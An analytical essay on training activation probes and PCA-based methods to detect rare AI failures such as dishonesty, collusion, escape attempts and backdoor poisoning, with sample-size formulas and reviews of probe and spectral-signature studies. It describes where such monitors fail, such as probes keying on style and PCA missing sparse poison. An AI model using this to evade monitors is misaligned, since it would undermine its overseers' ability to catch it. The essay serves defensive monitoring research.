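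These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so they are stronger evidence that weighting doesn't help than that it does harm. There is little reason to expect it to help, since weighting failures, like copying them, adds no information. It would not change a difference-of-means probe at all, because each class average stays the same. Attention probes improved substantially with weighting, but were still worse overall than linear probes that average over tokens.

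McKenzie and colleagues found the same ordering when they varied the size of their training set. The probe that averages over all tokens did best on small sets, and the attention probe did better only above a minimum amount of data. A developer with a handful of failures should therefore be wary of choosing a probe because it did best in a comparison on thousands of examples.

### Larger models

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 family, a set of open models of different sizes. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples to reach the same performance.

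The trend suggests that larger models represent spam and dishonesty more distinctly, or that more of their noise lies in directions that a penalised probe can ignore. Otherwise, probes on larger models would usually need more failures, because the activations are wider. When s is well below Δ, the number of failures needed is about ds²/Δ⁴, where d is the width. To keep this number constant, Δ has to grow by about 19% if the width doubles and by about 50% if it grows fivefold.

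The trend is uneven. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on emails and tested them on text messages, larger models still tended to do better, but some smaller ones, such as Qwen3-1.7B, beat the larger Qwen3-4B. Model size is therefore a rough guide at best to how many failures a probe will need. The trend also comes from models that were not trying to hide anything, and more capable models might be better at hiding.

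### Adapting a probe that already works

McKenzie and colleagues report that "just 32 labeled examples" from the setting where a monitor will run can make a clear difference. They first trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, half of them high-stakes. They then trained the probes further on a small number of examples from each of four other datasets, which cover harmful requests, tool use and medical notes. With 32 such examples, the mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it exceeded 0.97, which was better than prompting Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes.

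Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, so the improvement took 16 positives from each dataset. Those 16 only had to correct a probe that already had a useful direction from training on synthetic data. When McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the new examples alone, the probes did much worse if there were few examples. The synthetic data still helped when there were 256 new examples, but not as much.

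The two-cloud model shows why the starting point matters so much. For a difference-of-means probe, the separation formula can be rearranged as

s²/(Δ² − s²) = Δ²/(d/n + d/N).

The left side measures how accurate the probe's direction is. If two probes make independent errors, the value for their best weighted mix is the sum of their values. In the reference setting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 has a value of 0.29. Another 16 failures and 16 normal examples add 0.03, which raises the AUROC to about 0.92. A probe trained on only those 32 examples would have an AUROC of about 0.69, and a probe trained from scratch would need about 150 failures and 150 normal examples to reach 0.91.

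The measured rise to 0.94 is larger than the model predicts, another sign that detection can be easier with real activations than in the reference setting. However, this result is an improvement to an existing monitor. High-stakes conversations are also common and easy to describe, so GPT-4o could write thousands of them. Developers may be unable to generate that many examples of a failure they have seen three times and don't understand.

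### Probes that learn the wrong difference

More examples reduce random error in a probe's direction, but they can't remove an error that all the examples share. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect malicious requests from a model's activations. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. For some combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was close to zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

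Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the style of the requests rather than their harmfulness. They found that simple classifiers that count short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. They then ran controlled experiments on datasets with the harmful meaning removed, and found that the probes relied on the way a request phrases its instructions and on particular trigger words.

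A small extension of the two-cloud model reproduces the collapse. Suppose real harmfulness shifts the activations by 4 standard deviations, and the malicious training examples also share a style that shifts them by 8 in a perpendicular direction. With enough examples, the probe learns the sum of the two shifts and separates the two classes by 8.9 standard deviations on similar data. On data where neither class has that style, the separation drops to 1.8. If the harmless requests have the style and the malicious ones don't, the separation becomes −5.4, and the probe ranks almost every harmless request above every malicious one. Adding more examples from the original source would not change these results.

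McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by removing training examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. Their probe still gave a high-stakes label to a message about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and changed the label when they deleted the word "emergency". The probe could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

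The fewer the failures, the more likely they are to share an irrelevant property by chance. Suppose half of all runs begin with a polite opening that has nothing to do with failure. The chance that every failure has one is one in eight with three failures, and about one in a thousand with ten. Among a thousand independent properties like this, we should expect about 125 to appear in all three failures, but only about one to appear in all ten. Real failures are likely to have even more in common, because they often come from the same user or round of testing. Normal examples help a little by showing that an irrelevant property also occurs in runs that don't fail, but they can't show that failures occur without it.

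Kramár and colleagues concluded from their work on Gemini that probes need both a suitable architecture and training data from diverse sources to generalise broadly. Ten failures from ten different situations are therefore more useful for training a probe than ten variations on one incident.

Some probes do badly even on data similar to their training data. In an exploratory test on Llama-3.1-8B, half of 200 prompts told the model to collude with other agents. Linear probes on the last token's activation reached AUROCs of only about 0.60 to 0.66, and roughly 0.55 to 0.63 on scenarios left out of training. In the reference setting, about 80 examples per class would give an AUROC of 0.85. A signal size of about 2.2 would fit the collusion result better, and at that size a probe needs thousands of failures to reach s = 2.

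The labels may be part of the problem. They recorded whether the prompt told the model to collude, not whether it did, and a classifier given only the text of the prompts clearly separated the two groups. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model had no clear internal sign of collusion or whether the probes were applied in the wrong place.

### How far "reliable" goes

Tyagi and Heimersheim first presented *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. The title of the October 2026 version makes the stronger claim that activation probes are reliable with a handful of positives. The two abstracts are almost identical, and neither uses the word "reliable". Both claim that imbalanced training makes better use of each positive on average, and the results support this.

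Spam is an easy concept. Filters that count words caught much of it long before large language models existed, so its signal in the activations of Gemma-2-9b is probably strong. Dishonesty under pressure is closer to the failures developers worry about. But the benchmark deliberately elicits it, and a model that lies once in 100,000 conversations may do so for reasons the benchmark doesn't capture.

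Imbalanced training did less well on the text messages. With one to ten positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that it raised the AUROC by 0.012 compared with balanced training but lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, it lowered the AUROC by 0.011 and the detection rate by 0.059. They call these results inconclusive, but the detection rate fell in both ranges, and for a monitor of rare failures, the detection rate at few false alarms matters more than the AUROC. One possible reason for the weaker results is that training on 1,750 normal emails helps a probe classify emails but not text messages.

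The figures for one to ten positives on text messages are averages over the five best-performing probes. A developer with only a few failures would have to choose a probe without knowing which ones those were. The paper also includes results for probes with settings chosen by cross-validation, to imitate an expert's choice. For the linear probe, the penalty strength was chosen from values between 0.001 and 10,000. The cross-validation used a separate pool with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Positives in that pool aren't included in the count of training positives, so a tuned probe with "three positives" has in effect used more than three.

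Averages over ten seeds also don't show how reliable the method is for a developer, who has one batch of failures and gets one probe. If nine batches out of ten give an excellent probe and the tenth gives a useless one, the average still looks good, but the developer has a one in ten chance of getting the useless probe.

Each experiment also read a single layer of the model. *Testing few shot coup probes*, a LessWrong post, describes tests on models with hidden triggers, one of which makes the model answer incorrectly. How well the probes performed and how quickly they improved with real malicious examples both varied significantly with the layer and the method of averaging over tokens. It wasn't clear which of these choices was most realistic. In one setting, the results suggested that probes might not help much with catching the first couple of escape attempts, when a developer has the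 fewest examples to train on.

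## Can principal component analysis find the direction that marks a rare failure?

A developer with ten confirmed failures may also have millions of unchecked runs, some of which also contain failures. If failures shift the activations in one direction, they slightly increase how much the unchecked runs vary along that direction. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and it needs no labels. It can therefore find the failure direction in principle, but it needs an enormous number of runs when failures are rare.

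PCA first subtracts the average activation from every example. It then finds the direction along which the examples vary most, which is the first *principal component*. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

### The spiked covariance model

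The *spiked covariance model* is the simplest case in which there is a direction for PCA to find. Each example is noise with variance 1 in every direction, plus a random amount of movement along one fixed direction, the *spike*. If the movement has variance b, the true variance is 1 + b along the spike and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. With unlimited data, the first component is the spike, however small b is.

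With limited data, some directions show high variance by chance. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate this with 1,000 examples of pure noise in 500 dimensions. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but in a sample of m examples in d dimensions, the largest variance is about (1 + √(d/m))², which is 2.9 here. When they added extra variance of b = 1.5 along one direction, one component stood clearly above the rest. With b = 0.5, the variances looked like those of noise alone.

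The change happens at a sharp threshold, which takes its name from the mathematicians Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The first component carries information about the spike only if

b > √(d/m), or equivalently m > d/b².

Above the threshold, the angle θ between the first component and the spike satisfies

cos²θ = (1 − d/(mb²)) / (1 + d/(mb)),

as Baron (2026) derives in *Random matrix theory*, a set of lecture notes. Below it, cos θ is zero. These are limits for large d and m. In 4,096 dimensions a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the spike, so in practice "zero" means that PCA does about as well as a random guess.

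Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, note that if the data is Gaussian and the spike is equally likely to point in any direction, no method can estimate it below the threshold. Another method might still find a weak spike that PCA misses if the spike involves only a few coordinates, or if the data's distribution has a distinctive shape that the variance doesn't capture.

### The price of missing labels

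In a pool of unlabelled runs with a share p of failures, the overall average lies on the line between the two centres. Failures are centred (1 − p)Δ from it on one side, and normal examples pΔ on the other. The variance this adds along the line is

b = p(1 − p)Δ².

The movement along the spike takes only two values here, whereas the standard model makes it Gaussian. Baron's derivation uses only the average squared movement, so the threshold is the same once the pool contains many failures. For small p, PCA therefore needs more than about d/(p²Δ⁴) pooled examples, and these contain about d/(pΔ⁴) failures. In the reference setting (d = 4,096 and Δ = 4), the threshold falls at these values:

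| Share of failures p | Added variance b | Pooled examples | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 7,100 | 350 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 163,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 | 16 million | 16,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00016 | 160 billion | 1.6 million |

Suppose a developer has a million runs, of which 1,000 are failures. The failures raise the variance along their direction by 1.6%, but chance alone produces a direction with 13% extra variance, so PCA doesn't find the failure direction. If someone labelled the same 1,000 failures, a difference-of-means probe would catch 89% of new failures at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even a probe built from ten labelled failures, with a separation of only 0.78, would do better than PCA on 16 million unlabelled runs.

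Above the threshold, PCA improves quickly because the separation is s = Δ cos θ. The table compares how many failures each method needs at p = 1/1,000, assuming the labelled probe has unlimited normal examples.

| Target separation s | Labelled failures | Failures in an unlabelled pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 85 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 329 | 37,000 |

When b is small, the ratio between the last two columns is 1/(ps²), so working without labels multiplies the number of failures needed by about 1,000 for a poor monitor and by about 110 for a fairly good one. More failures are needed because the pooled covariance matrix contains noise from every run, including the 999 in 1,000 that carry no information about the direction, while the average of labelled failures contains noise from only those failures.

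The number of pooled examples needed grows with 1/p², so a developer can greatly reduce it by first filtering the runs to raise the share of failures. Suppose the failure only happens when the model uses a certain tool, and 2% of normal runs use that tool. Keeping only the runs that use it raises the share of failures from 0.1% to about 4.8%, and the number of failures needed to reach the threshold drops from 16,000 to about 370. This works only if the developer already knows something about where the failures occur.

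### Ordinary variation outranks the failures

All these figures assume equal noise in every direction. Real activations vary strongly with topic, language, format and length, and PCA ranks directions by total variance, whatever the cause. More data doesn't remove this ordinary variance, because it isn't sampling error.

In the earlier example, the i-th noisiest direction has variance 1/i. If failures occur once in 1,000 runs and shift the activations by four standard deviations along one of these directions, they raise its variance by 1.6%. That would move a direction from 1,000th place to 985th, or from 100th to 99th. Even if half of all runs were failures, the shift would only multiply the variance by five, so a direction that started below fifth place could not come first. PCA might recover the direction in 985th place accurately, but the developer would have hundreds of components above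 it and no indication of which one to watch.

Rescaling every direction to equal variance, or *whitening*, can help reveal the failure direction only if the developer has a separate estimate of the ordinary covariance, from runs known to be free of failures. Whitening with the covariance of the pool itself also removes the variance that the failures add, leaving every direction with a variance of exactly 1. The separate estimate must be accurate enough to reveal a 1.6% difference in one direction out of thousands. Bandeira and colleagues give noise that differs between directions as one reason why counting the components above the noise range is often too simplistic in practice.

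### Spectral signatures

PCA has nonetheless worked well on a related problem, detecting *backdoor attacks*. In a backdoor attack, someone adds examples with a hidden trigger to a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that PCA on a network's activations can pick out these poisoned examples.

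"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In a typical attack, the researchers drew a small mark on pictures of aeroplanes, labelled them as birds, and added 250 or 500 of them to the bird images, which they called 5% and 10% poisoning. They trained an image classifier on this data and recorded its hidden activations. For each label, they scored every image by its squared distance from the label's average along the first principal component of the activations. They then deleted the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the poisoned images they assumed were present, and retrained the network.

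For eight attacks in Tran and colleagues' main results, the method left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images at 10% poisoning. At 5%, it removed all 250 in four attacks and left between 7 and 57 in the others. The network had learned the attack that left 57 least well, with the trigger working 74% of the time. After retraining, the triggers worked about as rarely as on a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase the ordinary variance.

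Much of the method's success came from examining one label at a time. The 250 poisoned images made up only 0.5% of the whole training set, but 4.8% of the images labelled as birds. Restricting the analysis to that label also removed most of the ordinary variation, since the other images were real birds. The network is also likely to represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger reliably predicts the label. When Tran and colleagues applied the method to the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

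Their figures for two attacks suggest that, if each attack added 500 images as in their plots, the centres of the poisoned and clean activations were roughly 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations apart, measured along the noisiest ordinary direction. The poison then added 1.3 and 2.6 times the variance of that direction, enough to dominate the first component. If 1 in 1,000 images were poisoned, the same shifts would add only 1.6% and 3.2% of that variance.

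Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works when Δ² is at least 6/p, with Δ measured against the noisiest direction. To meet this condition, the failures must add about six times the largest ordinary variance, which requires a signal size of about 11 at a share of 4.8%, 77 at 1 in 1,000, and 775 at 1 in 100,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and neither attack appears to meet it. It is stricter than the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold because it covers noise of any shape with bounded variance and guarantees that deleting the extreme examples removes nearly all the poisoned ones.

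SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses the problem of ordinary variance. It estimates the covariance of the clean examples with methods that a small contaminated minority can't distort much, then rescales the data with that estimate so that the poisoned examples stand out. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against small synthetic training sets, where it separated poisoned from clean samples on one image dataset but was never more than 50% accurate on another. The sampling threshold still applies even with perfect rescaling. With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, five failures would have to lie about 30 standard deviations from the normal centre before PCA could find them.

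### Below one percent

Later tests on models that read computer code used poisoning rates closer to those that matter for rare failures. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of the examples flagged by spectral signatures were truly poisoned when 1% of the data was poisoned. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on two datasets with much less poison, one with 8 poisoned examples in 10,000 and the other with 20 in 300,000, and it found no poisoned examples in either.

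A model can reliably learn a behaviour, such as a backdoor, from far fewer examples than PCA needs to find it. With 8 poisoned examples in 10,000, the model CodeT5+ gave the attacker's chosen output more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. With 20 in 300,000, CodeT5 did so 83% of the time for the simplest trigger.

The threshold predicts a drop of this kind. The activations came from CodeBERT, a model with 768 dimensions. Under equal noise, PCA on 10,000 examples needs a signal size of about 5.3 to detect the poison when 1% of the examples (100) are poisoned, and about 18.6 when only 8 are. With 20 poisoned examples in 300,000, it needs about 27.5. This last case is harder than the one with 8 because the additional 290,000 or so clean examples outweigh the 12 additional poisoned ones.

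Another method, *activation clustering*, sorts the activations into groups and looks for a suspicious one. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study found that it caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples when they made up 0.5% of the data.

Detection can also fail when a large share of the data is poisoned. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), spectral signatures reached an AUROC of only 0.545 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, close to chance, and clustering flagged no examples. A rule in the clustering method prevented it from flagging any group in this test, but the paper doesn't explain why the spectral scores failed. An ordinary direction with more variance than the poison would produce such a result, but the paper doesn't confirm that this happened.

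### When the direction involves only a few coordinates

*Sparse PCA* assumes that the spike has only q non-zero coordinates out of d. An algorithm then has much less to estimate, but it has to find out which coordinates are non-zero. *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (Deshpande and Montanari, 2016) compares several ways to find them. *Diagonal thresholding* keeps the coordinates with the largest variances and runs PCA on those. *Covariance thresholding* shrinks all entries of the covariance matrix towards zero, so that the small ones become zero, and then finds the leading component. An exhaustive search tries every possible set of q coordinates.

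The table gives their growth rates for a weak spike. The last column is for the reference setting with failures in 1 run in 1,000, assuming the failure direction involves ten coordinates. It omits constant factors, except for PCA, where the constant is 1.

| Method | Pooled examples needed | With q = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | d/b² | 16 million |
| Diagonal thresholding | q² log d/b² | 3.3 million |
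| Covariance thresholding | q² log(d/q²)/b² | 1.5 million |
| Exhaustive search | q log d/b² | 330,000 |

The missing constants can cancel much of the gain. If the direction is spread equally over ten coordinates, the variance of each rises by only 0.16%. Distinguishing that rise from chance variation among 4,096 coordinates takes about 13 million examples, so diagonal thresholding hardly improves on ordinary PCA. The exhaustive search needs the fewest examples by far, but it would have to try about 4 × 10²⁹ sets of coordinates.

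There is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap, based on the conjecture that finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network is computationally hard. If the conjecture is right, fast methods can beat PCA only when q is at most on the order of √d, which is 64 coordinates in the reference setting. Feldman and colleagues studied spikes of about this size and found that a well-chosen form of thresholding always beats ordinary PCA, by a margin that disappears as q grows.

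A real failure is unlikely to involve so few of a model's raw coordinates. It is more likely to be sparse in the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but there are usually far more latents than raw coordinates to search.

### Clustering and the shape of the data

Clustering groups similar runs together, but in the reference setting the runs most similar to a failure are almost all normal. The similarity of two runs is the inner product of their activations, measured from the normal centre. Two failures have an inner product of Δ² = 16 on average, but chance moves the inner product of any two runs by about 64 in either direction. Among a million normal runs, the one most similar to a given failure would have an inner product of about 300 with it.

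Choosing useful coordinates before clustering can reduce the noise. Jin, Ke and Wang (2015), in *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, worked out when this succeeds. If the useful coordinates are few but individually strong, the best fast approach is to select them first and then run PCA. If they are many and weak, selection fails, but PCA on all the coordinates can still sort the examples correctly. In some cases between these two, sorting is possible in principle, but no known fast method achieves it.

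These results are for two equally common groups. With p = 1/2 in the reference setting, b is 4 and PCA passes its threshold at 256 examples, compared with 16 million at p = 1/1,000. Success in sorting patients or cells into groups of similar size is therefore weak evidence that PCA can find rare failures.

Chen, Jin and Ke's *Subject clustering by IF-PCA and several recent methods* (2023) describes a version of this approach that selects coordinates by the shape of their distribution, not their variance. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and that of a bell curve. The method did well on gene-activity data from tissue samples and single cells. But if 1 in 1,000 examples is a failure, the failures can directly shift a cumulative distribution by at most 0.001, however far they lie from the other examples. With 4,096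 coordinates to check, it takes several million examples to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

Measures that give more weight to extreme values are better suited to rare failures. One is *excess kurtosis*, which uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the average and equals zero for a bell curve. In the reference setting with p = 1/1,000, failures raise the variance along their direction by only 1.6%, but they raise the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 0.25. If a developer already has a candidate direction, this change reaches four standard errors with roughly 6,000 runs, compared with about 125,000 for the change in variance. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on a direction's variance, so a high-variance direction won't outrank the failure direction as long as its values follow a bell curve.

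*Projection pursuit* searches all directions for the one along which the data look least like a bell curve. The number of dimensions is again a problem, because every run lies about 64 standard deviations from the average in its own direction. In a pool of m runs, each run therefore adds 64⁴/m to the kurtosis along that direction. With a million runs this is about 17, far above the 0.25 that the failures produce. A plain search for the highest kurtosis would return directions that point at single runs until the pool reached about 68 million runs, four times what PCA needs. Limiting each run's influence would remove these false peaks, but the search would still have to find one faint peak among a vast number of directions.

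Real activations also depart from the bell curve for many harmless reasons. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Basque and Basque shifts the activations by four standard deviations, the Basque direction has the same variance and kurtosis as the failure direction. A developer would still have to read some of the runs at the far end of each direction to learn which one marks failures.

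## Does compressing activations before training a probe save failure examples?

PCA can still be useful when it can't find the failure direction. A developer can run it on millions of normal examples, keep the k directions with the most variance, and train a probe on only the activations' coordinates along them. The probe then has k weights to fit from the few failures, instead of thousands. The number of failure examples this saves depends on how much of the difference between failures and normal examples lies in those k directions.

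### The compression formula

The *retained share* f is the fraction of the squared signal size Δ² that survives compression. The squared distance between the two centres falls from Δ² to fΔ², and the squared error in the failures' average falls from about d/n to k/n. With ample normal data, the separation becomes

s = fΔ² / √(fΔ² + k/n).

In the reference setting (d = 4,096 and Δ = 4), a probe trained on ten failures in the full space has a separation of 0.78 and catches 6% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows the results for a probe trained on the same ten failures if the developer keeps k = 32 directions.

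| Retained share f | Separation s | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest possible s | Compression helps if failures number fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.65 | 91% | 4.00 | no limit |
| 90% | 3.43 | 87% | 3.79 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 2.39 | 53% | 2.83 | 250 |
| 30% | 1.70 | 26% | 2.19 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 6% | 1.26 | 6 |
| 0.8% | 0.07 | 1% | 0.35 | never helps |

The highest possible separation is Δ√f, which the probe approaches as the number of failures grows. More failures can't recover the signal in the discarded directions, so compression that loses any signal eventually becomes a handicap. Setting the compressed and uncompressed formulas equal shows that compression helps only while

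n < (f²d − k) / (f(1 − f)Δ²).

With very few failures, this condition reduces to f > √(k/d), a threshold of about 9% for 32 directions out of 4,096. A developer can therefore discard more than 99% of the directions, lose about nine-tenths of the squared signal, and still break even. With ten failures, the break-even share is 11%, which is why the 10% row does slightly worse than the full space.

Compression can greatly reduce the number of failures needed. Reaching s = 2 takes about 85 failures in the full space, but with 32 directions that keep the whole signal, a single failure gives s = 2.3. If the directions keep half the squared signal, reaching s = 2 takes four failures. If they keep a quarter or less, the probe can't reach s = 2 with any number of failures.

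### Which directions to keep

The last row of the table describes a *random projection*, which keeps k directions chosen without looking at the data. On average it retains a share k/d of the squared signal, so the formula multiplies the full-space separation by √(k/d). With 32 directions the multiplier is 0.088, whatever the number of failures, and keeping half the separation takes 1,024 directions.

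This is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random projections roughly preserve the relative distances between points. The projection shrinks the distance between the two centres and the distance of each activation from its own centre by the same factor. But the noise along any single direction stays the same size, and a linear probe has to detect the shift against that noise.

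If noise were equal in every direction, PCA on normal examples would do no better than a random projection, because every direction would have the same variance and PCA's choice among them would be arbitrary. Compression reduces the number of failure examples needed only if the choice of directions reflects information about where failures lie. A developer who keeps the top principal components of normal activations assumes that failures shift activations along directions in which ordinary runs also vary a lot. This assumption is reasonable if a failure involves properties also found in ordinary text, such as hostility or a request for secrecy. It is less reasonable for behaviour that ordinary text never requires.

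A ridge penalty also favors failures along the noisiest directions, but more gradually than compression does. In the earlier example where the i-th noisiest direction has variance 1/i, suppose a developer keeps the 100 noisiest directions and rescales them by their noise. With ten failures and Δ = 4, the separation is 3.14 for a failure along any of those 100 directions and zero for a failure along the 101st. The ridge probe from that example gives less separation on the 100th direction (2.16) but keeps some on the 1,000th (0.46). Full rescaling without compression does equally well in every direction, so it is the safest choice for a developer who has no idea where the failure lies.

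The formula also gives a rule for when to keep one more direction. If the directions already kept contain a squared signal of S = fΔ², another direction with squared shift g improves the probe when g is greater than about

S / (nS + 2k).

With ten failures and 32 directions that hold the whole signal, the threshold for g is about 0.07, or a shift of 0.27 standard deviations. But an estimate of the shift along a single direction from ten failures has a standard error of 0.32. The threshold is always below 1/n, the variance of that estimate, so a developer can't reliably tell from the failures alone which individual directions are worth keeping. A developer can get some guidance on which k to use by training on ten examples of a common type of failure at a time and testing on the others, though the best k for the rare type may differ.

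### Theory for regression on principal components

The formula takes f as given. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyse a related problem in which the quality of the directions depends on the amount of unlabelled data. They run PCA on unlabelled examples that have extra variance in one direction, and keep the top k components. They then fit a linear regression on a different set of examples, each labelled with a weighted sum of its coordinates plus noise. Their formulas are exact in the limit where the dimension and both sample sizes grow in proportion, and they agree closely with simulations in 500 dimensions with about 300 unlabelled and 300 labelled examples.

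Two of the three parts of the error in the learned weights are *missing signal* and *leaked signal*. The missing signal is the part of the true weights that lies in the discarded directions, plus any part in the kept directions that there are too few labelled examples to determine. The leaked signal appears when PCA captures the high-variance direction only partly. The kept and discarded coordinates are then correlated, so the regression wrongly attributes effects of the discarded coordinates to the kept ones. The leaked signal stayed small in the settings that Njaradi and colleagues examined.

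The third part, the *variance*, comes from noise in the labels and from the remaining discarded signal, which acts as additional noise. The regression multiplies this noise by a factor that depends on the number of kept directions per labelled example. The factor is 1 at 0.5 directions per example, 9 at 0.9, 10 at 1.1, and 1 again at 2. Without a penalty on large weights, keeping about as many directions as labelled examples is therefore the worst choice. A difference-of-means probe has no such peak in variance, because it estimates each weight separately.

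Njaradi and colleagues found three regimes when the labels depend mainly on the high-variance direction:

| Unlabelled examples | Labelled examples | Best number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Nearly all, because PCA can't find the useful direction |
| Many | Few | Few |
| Any number | Many | Nearly all, because the labels are enough to learn every weight |

The change between the first two regimes is abrupt because the error has one minimum near full size and another near the smallest size. As unlabelled data accumulates, the best size jumps from one to the other.

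The boundary of the third regime has a simple form when unlabelled data is unlimited. Let R be the squared length of the true weights divided by the variance of the label noise, and let a be the share of the squared weights along the high-variance direction. Discarding the last few directions stops helping once the number of labelled examples exceeds

d × (1 + 1/(R(1 − a))).

With R = 9 and a = 75%, this is about 1.4d, or 5,900 examples in 4,096 dimensions. With noisier labels (R = 1), it rises to 5d, or about 20,500 examples. If the labels depended only on the high-variance direction, compression would help with any number of labels.

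Compression helps less when the useful direction differs from the high-variance direction. In simulations where the two were 45 degrees apart, PCA on unlabelled data helped only when there were many unlabelled examples and few labelled ones. A ridge penalty also narrows the range of sample sizes in which compression helps, because the penalty controls some of the same noise. Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes already had a ridge penalty, so compression would probably have saved fewer positives than the equal-noise formula suggests.

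In this theory every labelled example is equally informative, so the position of the boundary doesn't hold for rare classes. If a developer has ten failures and a million labelled normal examples, the ten failures still limit the probe, even though the total number of examples would put the developer well inside the third regime, where compression is unnecessary.

### Pythia and the size of the labelled set

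Njaradi and colleagues also tested their predictions on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. In the main test, they ran PCA on 512-dimensional activations from the smallest model they used, which has 70 million parameters, using up to 102,400 passages of its training text. They then trained linear probes to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using from 100 to 67,349 labelled sentences and from 2 to 512 PCA directions.

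With 2,000 labelled sentences, the probes did best with an intermediate number of directions, and snapshots from later in training gained more from strong compression. With all 67,349 sentences, accuracy kept rising as the probes used more directions. Both results fit the theory. But with only about 100 sentences, the best number was high again, which Njaradi and colleagues say is consistent with a weak match between sentiment and the directions in which ordinary text varies most.

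A weak match can't be the whole explanation in the two-cloud model, because the break-even share falls as failures become scarcer. Any compression that helps with 2,000 examples should therefore also help with 100. Chance is another possible explanation. Njaradi and colleagues note that the best number of directions varied more between runs at the smallest sample sizes. On WNLI, a language-understanding task with only 634 training examples, the average best number rose from 12 to 37 when they replaced 80% of the labels with random ones, although the theory predicts a fall. They attribute this rise to instability too.

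Replacing 80% of the labels with random ones lowered the best number of directions, as predicted, by an average over nine tasks of 40% for the smallest model and 51% for one with 410 million parameters. The best number also varied widely between tasks, from about 12 to 432 of 512 directions on the smallest model. Part of this variation reflects differences in the amount of labelled data, but copying a value of k from another problem would still be risky.

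Choosing the number of directions after seeing the test results makes compression look better than it would be in use. Njaradi and colleagues report that PCA with a tuned number of directions always matched or beat the full space. PCA could hardly have done worse, because the full 512 dimensions were one of the options and they chose the number using the same 872 sentences that they used to measure accuracy. A developer with ten failures has no such labelled set to tune on.

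Even the smallest labelled set was generous compared with what a monitor for rare failures would have. It had one sentence for every five dimensions, and the two classes were roughly balanced. The same ratio in 4,096 dimensions would require about 800 examples, roughly 400 of them failures. Compression helped with 2,000 sentences, which is equivalent to about 16,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The Pythia results therefore support compression at moderate sample sizes but provide little evidence about whether it helps with only ten failures.

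### Truncation tests on language models

Other experiments from 2026 tested whether keeping a fixed number of principal components made the probe worse. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. Keeping only 64 components changed the AUROC of their difference-of-means probe by less than one percentage point at every layer.

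Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, kept 100 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B at each layer. Their logistic regression probes performed almost identically with and without this step. When they trained probes on progressively smaller samples, the probes came close to their best AUROC with 10 to 100 texts, counting both classes. The same was true with all 4,096 dimensions, so compression didn't noticeably reduce the number of texts needed.

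Discarding 98% of the dimensions made little difference to probes trained on a few dozen texts, which suggests that the discarded directions contributed little noise as well as little signal. If noise were equal in every direction, discarding so many should have improved the probes. The ridge penalty that Quaremba and colleagues used on their probes already reduced the influence of low-variance directions, and noise in those directions hardly affects a plain difference of means.

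For the same reason, the test by Yao and colleagues could easily have missed a signal in low-variance directions. A direction with little variance can still hold a large share of the signal, so their explanation that the 64th component contains well under 1% of the variance does not rule out such a signal.

Suppose a failure shifts the activations by one standard deviation along the noisiest direction and by four along the 1,000th, with the variance of the i-th direction again equal to 1/i. With unlimited data, a plain difference-of-means probe has a separation of 1.02 in the full space and 1.00 with only the top 64 components, and its AUROC is about 0.76 in both cases. A probe that rescales the directions by their noise would have a separation of 4.1 and an AUROC of 0.998 in the full space. Truncation would discard 94% of the squared signal while barely changing the simpler probe's performance.

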